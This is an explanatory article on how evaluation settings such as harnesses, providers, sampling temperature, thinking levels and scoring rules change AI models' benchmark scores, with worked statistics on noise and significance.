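# How evaluation settings change the measured performance of AI models

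## What a test score measures besides the model

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release an AI model, and buyers, researchers and governments use the scores to compare models and follow progress. A score is usually reported as a percentage beside the model's name. Whoever runs the test has to write the prompt, set how much text the model may produce, decide whether it may search the web, and write the code that picks the answer out of the reply. These choices are the evaluation settings, and the score depends on them as well as on the model.

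Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can work with at once, including the instructions, the question and whatever it has written so far. Most evaluators run tests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, rather than through a chat app. The harness, which some sources call a "scaffold", is the software around the model during a test. It consists of the prompts, tools, control loop, context handling, retries and limits. Access conditions are everything about how the evaluator reached and configured the model, beyond the model's name and the test questions. They include the harness, the API or app, the company whose machines ran the model, and every setting used.

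### From question to score

GPQA Diamond is a very simple benchmark. It has 198 expert-written multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, divides any test into a dataset, a "solver" that produces an answer and contains most of the settings, and a scorer.

The harness first turns the stored question into a prompt. It orders the four options, adds instructions, and may put a system prompt (text ahead of the conversation) in front. The model developer Liquid AI, for example, derives the order of the options from the question's text so that it stays the same in every run, according to its *GPQA Diamond* documentation. If the evaluator works in a chat product, custom instructions and saved memory can also enter the prompt, even though no one typed them for the test.

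Next the harness sends the prompt to a provider, the company that runs the model. A model with downloadable weights may have a dozen providers, and the choice can affect its score. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested several such models on GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider. One of them, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst, according to the description of the results chart in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Part of that gap comes from failed requests, which Epoch AI counted as wrong answers after up to three retries.

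The model then generates its reply one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn. Because of the draw, the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on the next. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that setting the temperature to zero doesn't fully remove this variation, because the way a provider batches requests also affects the output.

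Current models usually write out private reasoning before they answer. The thinking level controls how much they write, and a token limit may end the reasoning early. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, needs more than 32,000 tokens to be tested properly on GPQA Diamond, and that some providers set a lower limit. A reply cut off during the reasoning contains no answer and scores zero. A requested setting may also fail to reach the model. When Epoch AI specified thinking levels through an intermediary service, one provider never received them, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

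GPQA Diamond normally involves no tools. Where a test allows them, the model can request to run code or search the web instead of giving a final answer. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This cycle can repeat for hours. Tool use also adds settings: which tools are available, whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the context, what happens when the context window fills up, and how long the run may last.

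The scorer has to find the answer in the model's reply, which for multiple choice typically means searching for a pattern like "Answer: C". A model that knows the right answer but ignores the format gets no credit. Among the older models that Epoch AI tested, Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which Epoch AI attributes to formatting. Nathan Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes an alternative, log-likelihood scoring, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options instead of sampling a reply. This suits models early in training, which can't yet answer in a clean format, but generating an answer is closer to how people use a finished model.

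Multiple-choice benchmarks are easy to grade because each answer is a single letter. Other benchmarks run the model's code against a test suite or have a second language model judge the answer. When a language model is the judge, the choice of judge is also an evaluation setting.

Last comes the step from graded answers to a single number. If the model answers each question several times, the evaluator can report the average, take a majority vote, or report pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. These measure different things. The standard way to estimate pass@k is to draw n answers per question, count the c correct ones, and compute

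1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. The evaluator then averages the result over the questions. Take a question that a model gets right in 3 of 10 attempts. Its pass@1 is 30%. Its pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, from the same ten answers.

### The harness as a loop

A stricter definition of a harness helps with longer tasks. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models under five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, which required specifying exactly what was being swapped. It defines a harness as three procedures that operate on a stored state. That state holds the history so far, the files, any plan, the condition of the task environment and the remaining budget.

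One procedure builds the model's context for its next turn by selecting instructions, tool descriptions and history from the state. The model responds with an action. A second procedure executes the action, collects the result and updates the state, sometimes summarizing older material. A third checks whether to stop, and if not, the cycle repeats.

The harness can do little to help or hurt performance on a multiple-choice question, where its loop runs only once, but it can do a lot over fifty turns. If it leaves evidence out of the context, the model can't use that evidence to choose its next action, and if it stops the model too early, a half-finished task becomes a failure. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a score as a measurement of a particular model in a particular harness. In their experiment, the harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation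 in scores. Lambert also counts the serving software, the hardware and the grader as part of what a score measures.

### Four versions of one test

Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA Diamond and found that no two were the same, even though the test is a plain one.

| Implementation | Instruction to reason | Answer format requested | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
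| EleutherAI, lm-evaluation-harness | Yes | None | None | 0.0 (models reached by API) |
| OpenAI, simple-evals | Yes | Last line gives "Answer:" and a letter | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | No | Final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq, openbench | No | Last line gives "Answer:" and a letter | One generic sentence | 0.5 |

Epoch AI's own runs use a fifth variant, with an empty system prompt and the API's default temperature. None of the variants is wrong. They differ because several competent teams each wrote their own version of the same small program.

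At least once, two organizations have reported very different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings but couldn't say which ones, because developers often leave out the prompt and temperature they used. For eight more recent leading models, one per developer, Epoch AI compared published scores with its own measurements and found no difference larger than chance could explain. For GPT-5, the published score was 85.7% and Epoch AI's was 84.5%.

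Epoch AI also ran gpt-oss at a high thinking level on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. These scores are below the frontier, as Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* dates the benchmark's saturation to the winter of 2025. Developers cite margins like six points in launch announcements, but Epoch AI reported that the differences were not statistically significant and that repeated runs of the same implementation varied over a similar range.

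### How big a gap chance can produce

Six points on 198 questions is 12 questions. To judge whether 12 is a lot, one needs the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run value by luck alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for answers that are simply right or wrong: multiply the share right by the share wrong, divide by the number of questions, and take the square root. For an accuracy of 77%, the middle of Epoch AI's range,

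√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.030

or 3 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a single run at 77% is compatible with anything from 71% to 83%.

A comparison involves two such errors. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The observed gap of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because two runs with no real difference between them would show a gap at least that large about one time in six. By convention, researchers call a gap significant when chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which here would require a gap of more than 8 points.

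This calculation is slightly too pessimistic because it treats the two runs as if each had its own set of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise from prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions happened to be in the test, and prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently on different occasions. Two runs on the same 198 questions share the same data noise and differ only in prediction noise. Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from comparisons of more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that the error of a difference between scores on shared questions is roughly the error of one run, which here is 3 points rather than 4.2.

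By that estimate, a gap of 6 points would be borderline significant if someone had chosen the two settings in advance. But the 74% and the 80% are the lowest and highest scores across several settings, and the extremes of a set of noisy scores lie far apart. Under the same rule of thumb, four runs with identical settings would on average show a gap of more than 4 points between the best and the worst. The trial found no effect of prompts or temperature on gpt-oss large enough to distinguish from noise on this test, but it can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 points.

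Running a test more often makes its score less noisy, but only up to a limit. Lambert reports run-to-run variation on GPQA of about 1.5 points (one standard deviation, from three runs each of 14 models), and averaging over many runs shrinks that towards zero. Averaging doesn't reduce the data noise, which comes from the limited number of questions. Epoch AI ran most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, and the results still had standard errors of 2 to 3 points because there were only 198 questions.

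Whether that remaining error matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of the wider accuracy need larger error bars, and NIST found pairs of models that might differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider universe. A claim that a higher thinking level helps "on science questions" is about the wider universe.

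Published error bars also tend to be too narrow. Miller's formula assumes the questions are independent. On a reading test where many questions share one passage, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Solomon Messing that the errors reported in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

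### Comparing runs question by question

When two runs use the same questions, an evaluator can learn more by comparing the results question by question than by subtracting one total from the other. Suppose someone changes a setting and reruns a test of 100 questions. Eight answers that were wrong are now right, three that were right are now wrong, and the other 89 are scored the same. The net gain is 5 points.

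The 89 unchanged questions give no evidence about which setting is better, so the test uses only the 11 that flipped. If the setting made no difference, each flip was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 8 or more heads in 11 tosses is 232/2048, about 11%. Since a split of 8 to 3 in the other direction would have been just as surprising, the evaluator doubles this to get a p-value of about 0.23, which is the chance that a setting with no effect would produce a split at least this lopsided. This procedure is called the exact McNemar test, or the sign test.

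The same net gain can be stronger or weaker evidence of a real change. A 5-point gain can come from 5 fixes and no breaks, with a p-value of 0.06, or from 25 fixes and 20 breaks, where p is about 0.55 and there is no reason to think that anything changed. You can't tell which case it was from the two percentages alone. A small test can still be convincing if the effect is large. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses an example with 8 fixes and 1 break among only 20 questions, which gives p = 0.04.

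Wang's statistical model of how difficulty varies between questions implies that an AI model with 77% accuracy, run twice with identical settings, would get about 35 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions right in one run and wrong in the other. An evaluator who reads the transcripts after changing a setting will therefore always find questions that the change seems to have fixed, even if it had no effect.

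Pairing the runs by question still makes the estimated difference between their scores more precise. If the two scores in the example were 70% and 75%, treating the runs as unrelated would give the difference a standard error of 6.3 points, while the question-by-question calculation gives 3.3. Without pairing, the evaluator would need nearly four times as many questions to get the same precision.

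Many published gaps between models are not significant even under this more sensitive kind of test. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, reanalysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists two models that disagreed on 241 questions of the commonsense test Winogrande, with one model right on 121 of them and the other right on 120. A test would need about 2.4 million questions to tell those two models apart.

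Detecting the effect of a setting takes fewer questions, but still more than most benchmarks have. If the 100-question example had used 200 questions with the same proportions (16 fixes and 6 breaks), p would have fallen to about 0.05. For a setting that changes the score by one point, with answers flipping at the same rate, reaching that p-value would take around 4,200 questions.

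## Temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling settings, the best known of which is temperature, control how the software picks each token of a model's reply. In controlled comparisons, changing the temperature has often left benchmark scores unchanged, but has sometimes moved them by ten points or more. It can also raise one kind of score while lowering another. Evaluators can no longer change the temperature on some recent models.

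### How temperature changes the odds

Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If the scores are z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and the temperature is T, then token i gets the probability

exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + exp(z₃ / T) + …)

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Dividing by a T below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and dividing by a T above 1 narrows them. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities, rounded, are:

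| Token's score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. The top token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, but only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

Small changes in these probabilities add up over a long answer. If tokens that could spoil the answer have a combined probability of 0.01% at each step, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 10% chance of containing at least one. If their probability is 0.1%, the chance is 63%. A bad token doesn't always ruin an answer, since a model that reasons at length can correct its mistakes.

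The formula doesn't work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software instead always picks the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding.

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, excludes unlikely tokens. The software adds up probabilities from the most likely token downwards, stops when the total reaches p, and draws only from the tokens it has counted. With top-p at 0.9 and T = 1, the first two tokens in the table total 91%, so the software drops the third and rescales the other two to 73% and 27%. At T = 2, the first two total only 81%, so all three remain. Two related settings are top-k, which keeps the k most likely tokens, and min-p, which drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

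Developers recommend different sampling settings for different models, so a single ranking can mix several. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested 32 models on their recall of obscure facts, using the settings recommended for each. They ran Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 1.0 with a top-k of 64, OLMo models at a temperature of 0.6, and models reached through an API at a temperature of 0.

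### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time, but on commercial APIs it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, begins its explanation with rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

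Thinking Machines found that differences between repeated runs don't mainly come from parallel computing, which is a common explanation. In that explanation, a graphics chip runs many calculations at once, and the order of the additions depends on which finishes first. But the operations that a language model uses to generate text normally avoid this kind of race. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same result each time.

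A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the results. These differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token. But once one token differs, the model bases later tokens on it, so the rest of the answer can change too.

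To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

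Only whoever runs the server can make that switch, so an evaluator who uses someone else's API at temperature zero still needs repeated runs to know how much the score varies. Fully repeatable output also hides the effect of chance without removing it. When two continuations are almost tied, the score depends on which one the model happened to pick, and rerunning the test will give the same result.

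Hardware can also affect scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, one model's score varied by up to 8 points between clusters and another's by up to 6. These runs used a temperature of 0.8, so the variation reflects both hardware and random sampling.

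### How success on a single question depends on temperature

A benchmark score averages over questions that can respond to temperature in opposite ways. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured this in the most detail in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* They tested four open-weight models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B) on programming problems, mathematics problems, and multiple-choice questions about what characters in a story believe. For each model and question, they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. They then plotted how the chance of success on a single attempt at each question changes with temperature.

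Nearly all the curves had one of two shapes. In the first, the model always succeeds at temperature zero, and its chance of success falls as the temperature rises. In the second, the model always fails at temperature zero, and its chance of success rises with temperature up to some best value, then falls.

With greedy decoding (temperature zero) and no outside source of randomness, the model gives the same answer every time, so its chance of success is either 0 or 1. At very high temperatures the output is close to random text, and the chance is near zero on any question. A curve with only one peak must therefore take one of the two shapes, either falling from 1 or rising from 0 before it falls. The single peak is an empirical finding, and Orly and colleagues report that only a negligible fraction of questions deviated from it, mostly by amounts that could be statistical error. The values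 at temperature zero are idealized, since greedy decoding on a busy server can sometimes give a right answer and sometimes a wrong one to the same question.

Many questions with the second shape are easy. Greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, but the model usually gets them right with a little randomness, and their best temperature is only slightly above zero. An evaluator who tests only at temperature zero would conclude that the model can't answer them.

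### One attempt or many

Because of these two shapes, the best temperature depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose a test has one question of each kind. At a low temperature, the model always solves the first question and never the second. At a high temperature, it solves the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.1.

With one attempt per question, the model scores 50% at the low temperature and 45% at the high temperature, the average of 80% on the first question and 10% on the second. With ten attempts, it still scores 50% at the low temperature, because it repeats the same right answer to one question and the same wrong answer to the other. At the high temperature, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.2¹⁰ for the first question, which is practically zero, and 0.9¹⁰ for the second, which is about 35%. The model therefore almost certainly solves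 the first question and has about a 65% chance of solving the second, for an average of about 83%.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| High temperature | 45% | 57.5% | 83% |

The high temperature already gives a higher score with two attempts. Two models with close pass@1 scores could therefore show a large gap on pass@10 that comes entirely from a difference in temperature.

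Pass@k assumes there is a way to identify a correct answer among the k attempts, such as a test suite for code. If the evaluator instead takes a majority vote over the ten high-temperature attempts, the model will nearly always get the first question right but usually miss the second, where nine attempts in ten are wrong. That would bring the score close to 50% and remove most of the advantage.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Suppose a model always refuses a particular request at temperature zero but complies 1% of the time at some higher temperature. A test at temperature zero would record a perfect refusal rate, but a user who sent the request 100 times at the higher temperature would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

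### Mixing temperatures

If different questions have different best temperatures, spreading attempts over several temperatures might help. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) tested this in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, using four small Qwen3 models and five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 attempts per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one greedy attempt, and counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share of questions solved was on average 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6.

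That comparison gave the mixed temperatures about twelve times as many attempts. To check whether the extra attempts explained the gain, Wu and colleagues drew 13,312 attempts from one of the models at a single temperature on AIME 2025, another set of 30 mathematics problems. The model seemed at first to solve more problems, but when they had GPT-5 check the reasoning, the new successes turned out to be lucky guesses. They concluded that more attempts at one temperature had not helped. This check covers only one model and one test, on which each problem is worth 3.3 points.

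They also describe hard problems that a model can solve at one temperature but not at another. In their main example, the model found 2 correct solutions in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if both temperatures were equally good, two successes would still occur at the same temperature half the time.

Orly and colleagues compared the strategies with equal numbers of attempts. For each number of attempts, they calculated the best way to divide them among temperatures. The best division beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of attempts. Most of this advantage disappeared when they allowed the single temperature to vary with the number of attempts, because the best temperature depends on that number. Dividing the attempts evenly over the whole range, as Wu and colleagues proposed, did somewhat worse than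 a well-chosen single temperature.

They give two reasons why mixing helps so little. One is that each temperature gets only a share of the attempts. For example, two hard questions might have different best temperatures, with the model solving each question 4% of the time at its own best temperature and almost never at the other's. An evaluator with 50 attempts per question could make 25 at each temperature, which gives a 64% chance of solving each question. Or the evaluator could make all 50 at a temperature in between. The chance of solving each question is then 78% if the model's success rate there is 3% per attempt, 64% if it is 2%, and 39% if it is 1%. Splitting the attempts therefore helps only when the in-between temperature cuts the success rate by more than half. For most pairs of questions of similar difficulty, the drop isn't that large, because the ranges of temperature that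 work reasonably well overlap.

The other reason is that the choice of temperature affects only some questions. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success, which is about 10 for a question the model solves a tenth of the time. With 50 attempts, the model will solve a question of hardness 2 at any sensible temperature and will almost never solve one of hardness 10,000. Temperature matters mainly for the questions in between, whose hardness is close to the number of attempts. Similar temperatures tend to work well for those questions, so one temperature can serve most of them.

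A temperature tuned for pass@1 may therefore be a poor choice for pass@100. An evaluator can tune the temperature on practice questions, even if their mix of difficulty doesn't closely match the real test's. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on a set with a heavily distorted mix, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% of the score on the original set.

### Effects on large tests

Most published scores use one attempt per question or an average over several, and temperature often changes these scores too little to measure. Pan and colleagues tested four open-weight models at T = 0 and T = 1, keeping everything else the same. Their test has 1,094 questions about facts on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. A model achieves "complete recall" if it gives both versions and nothing wrong.

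The complete-recall rate changed by at most 0.46 points. Between T = 0 and T = 1, it rose slightly for three models and fell slightly for the fourth, and their ranking did not change. McNemar tests on the individual questions showed no significant change (p ≥ 0.53), though a test of this size could miss an effect of about a point.

In their results, these changes are also small compared with ordinary variation between runs. Qwen3.6-35B scored 17.0% in the main ranking, where its temperature was 1, and 16.0% in the T = 1 run of the temperature comparison. The two runs apparently used the same settings, yet their scores differed by more than twice as much as any model's scores did between T = 0 and T = 1.

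Wu and colleagues likewise found that one model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same at all temperatures. The model attempted each question 1,024 times, so random variation between attempts has almost no effect on those averages.

In *Two Truths and A Lie?*, Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4, a proprietary model, found flaws in 13 engineering requirements from a NASA design challenge. They ran it 100 times at each of five temperatures from 0 to 1. They report that the model's errors changed only modestly with temperature, and not steadily in one direction. Results varied much more between runs at the same temperature. At 0.7, GPT-5.4 found a median of 40% of the flaws that experts had identified, but single runs found anywhere from 17% to 57%.

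The clearest exception is *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write code simulating mechanical systems, such as a Newton's cradle, from written descriptions. The study ran six open-weight models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. Each run had 1,000 tasks (50 systems with 20 sets of parameters each).

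Ministral 3 14B's success rate fell from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. That drop is far larger than chance would normally produce on 1,000 tasks, even after accounting for many tasks being variations of the same system. The two Gemma 4 models barely changed. The other models also got worse at higher temperatures when they ran with little or no reasoning.

As the temperature rose, GPT-OSS 20B did worse at its low thinking level and better at its medium level. An evaluator who tested temperature at only one of those levels would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. In response, Gerstmayr and colleagues ran models at temperature zero when reasoning was off and at their default temperature, usually around 1, when it was on.

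The type of task probably explains part of the contrast with factual recall. A simulation succeeds only if the code runs, the parts connect correctly, every parameter is right, and the motion matches an expert's version, so one badly sampled token can make it fail. In the recall test, answers were at most three sentences long, many wordings were acceptable, and the models normally reasoned before answering. But this compares two separate studies, and neither varied the type of task while keeping the models fixed.

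### Effects on small mathematics tests

Larger effects appear in research on small reasoning models, which often relies on very short tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

They first measured how much scores vary when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed gives different draws under the same settings. Over 20 seeds, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The paper describes variations of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations, but 15 is too high for AIME. If the model answers the 30 problems independently, the standard deviation can't exceed √(0.25 / 30), or about 9 points. The larger figures are more likely to be the gap between the best and worst seeds. Even so, a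 single run on such a test is a poor measure of a model's performance.

They then varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p at 0.9, and averaged scores over 10 seeds on the two short tests. The average scores differed by up to 15 points between temperatures. When they varied top-p instead, with the temperature at 0.8, the differences reached 8 points. Higher temperatures generally led to better peak scores but more variation between runs, while higher top-p values improved scores without increasing that variation. Both ranges included greedy decoding or its equivalent, since a top-p of zero leaves only the most likely token.

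Some of the 15 points is noise. Averaging over 10 seeds reduces the standard deviation on AIME to at most about 3 points. At that maximum, the best and worst of eleven such averages would differ by about 9 points by chance alone. The largest effect was well above that, so temperature probably mattered for at least one of these models. The direction of the effect is consistent with the result for GPT-OSS 20B, since all nine models write out their reasoning before they answer.

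By contrast, Epoch AI found no clear effect of temperature when it tested gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, but it used a larger model and a longer test.

Published comparisons of small reasoning models have rarely held these settings constant. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings used to test about twenty models on AIME 2024. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, top-p from 0.8 to 1, and the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 64. When they retested several 1.5-billion-parameter models under uniform conditions, many scored substantially lower than in the original papers. The apparent gains over the model they started from were within the range of that model's own chance variation.

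Some researchers recommend running small tests at least 10 times and comparing each model at the temperature and top-p that suit it best. Using one temperature for all models favors those that happen to suit it, even though it may look fairer. But if an evaluator tries eleven temperatures on 30 problems and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the temperature on one set of problems and reporting the result on another.

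### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Some leading models don't let users change the temperature. Shefa and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is one of them. They ran their temperature experiment on GPT-5.4, from March 2026, because it was the latest model from either OpenAI or Anthropic that let them change the temperature while leaving the other settings at their defaults. Google still offered the setting for Gemini 3, but its developer guide recommends keeping the default of 1.0. Developers increasingly offer the thinking level as the main control instead.

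This complicates comparisons between older and newer models. Shefa and colleagues tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2024 and April 2026. They set the temperature to 0.7 where they could and used the default elsewhere, so some of the models differed in temperature as well as in age. Temperature had little effect on GPT-5.4, so it is unlikely to explain the large gaps they found, such as a median detection rate of 3% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 33% for Opus 4.7. It would be harder to rule out as the cause of a gap of a few points.

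Gerstmayr and colleagues also used different settings for different models in their main ranking. They ran most open-weight models at temperature zero without reasoning, but ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2 at their default API settings. The two proprietary models' lead therefore reflects a difference in settings as well as in ability.

A provider that doesn't support a setting can return an error, which the evaluator will notice, or accept the request and ignore the value. If the provider ignores the value, the evaluator may publish the temperature set in their code even though it had no effect. An intermediary between the evaluator and the provider can also drop a setting, as happened with the thinking levels in Epoch AI's tests.

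Pan and colleagues, for example, list a temperature of 0 for all the models they reached through an API, including Claude Opus 4.8. If that model has the same restriction as Opus 4.7, it can't have run at 0, and no one could repeat the run with the published settings. Their ranking probably wouldn't change much, since temperature had almost no effect on the four models they tested it on.

An evaluator can check whether a temperature setting takes effect by sending one open-ended prompt many times at T = 0 and again at T = 1. The T = 0 answers may not be identical, because of the batching effect, but they should match for much longer before they diverge. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers shared their first 102 tokens. If the T = 0 answers diverge as early and as often as the T = 1 answers, the setting is probably not reaching the model.

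## Thinking level

The thinking level, which vendors also call "reasoning effort" or "effort", sets how much a model reasons before and between its answers. The effect of raising it varies widely, from −22 to +27 points of accuracy in one set of 36 comparisons. A level's name doesn't stand for a fixed amount of reasoning, and developers sometimes change the default level when they release a new model.

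### How models learn to reason at different lengths

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how developers train a model to reason before it answers. The model attempts mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. A right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which published its training method for the R1 model, rewarded only the final answer and its format, not the steps in between. The model still learned to explain its steps, backtrack and correct its own mistakes.

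This produces a model that reasons, but to reason briefly or at length on request, the model must also receive the level as part of its input during training. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that Anthropic sends the level to the model with the prompt, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. The model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are the same at every level.

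A simple way to teach this, though not necessarily Anthropic's way, is to penalize the model for each token it uses, with a penalty that depends on the level. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the model loses 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens of reasoning at the low level and 0.01 at the high level. On some problem, another 4,000 tokens would raise the chance of success from 60% to 75%, adding 0.15 points on average. The penalty for those tokens is 0.4 points at the low level, so training favors stopping, but only 0.04 at the high level, so training favors continuing. If the chance of success is already 99%, stopping is better at both levels. A model trained this way would use extra tokens mainly where they help, which is roughly how Hallie describes Claude's behavior on simple tasks.

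At a higher thinking level, Claude models read more files, run more tests and get further through a task before checking in with the user, according to Hallie. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* adds that lower levels lead to fewer and terser tool calls. In a test with tools, the level therefore affects both how much evidence the model collects and how long it thinks about that evidence.

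### Token budgets, named levels and adaptive thinking

For older Claude models, the evaluator set a fixed thinking budget, such as 4,096 tokens, and the model could use up to about that many for reasoning. A named level has no token count attached. Anthropic calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A separate setting still places a hard limit on total output.

Recent Claude models also use adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. The thinking level influences that decision, so at low levels the model may skip reasoning on an easy question. Even at high levels, it may skip reasoning on a turn where it only has to process the result of a tool call.

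With adaptive thinking, two questions in the same benchmark can get very different amounts of reasoning even when they are run at the same level. The evaluator can choose the level but has to measure how many tokens the model used. A fixed budget could at least give every question the same allowance.

A model's top setting may do something other than lengthen its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, comes in three sizes with five or six settings each. According to Raschka, the Ultra setting works at about the same level as Max, the setting below it, but splits the work among four subagents to finish sooner. A comparison of Max with Ultra is therefore partly a comparison of harnesses.

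### The same name on different models

Anthropic's current models have five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh ("extra high") and max. The models differ in their default level and in whether a developer can turn thinking off.

| Model | Default level in the API | Can a developer turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | High | Yes, at high or below |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | Only the thinking before the first response, at high or below |
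| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Yes, at high or below |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | No |

If an evaluator tests Opus 5 with a script that doesn't set a thinking level, then reruns it with only the model's name changed to Opus 5.5, the default level drops from high to medium. The lower level reduces reasoning, but Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* reports that the new model tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at xhigh and max. The script runs without an error, but the difference between the two scores reflects both the new model and a change in the amount of reasoning. The price per token also fell by a fifth, so the costs of the two runs aren't directly comparable either.

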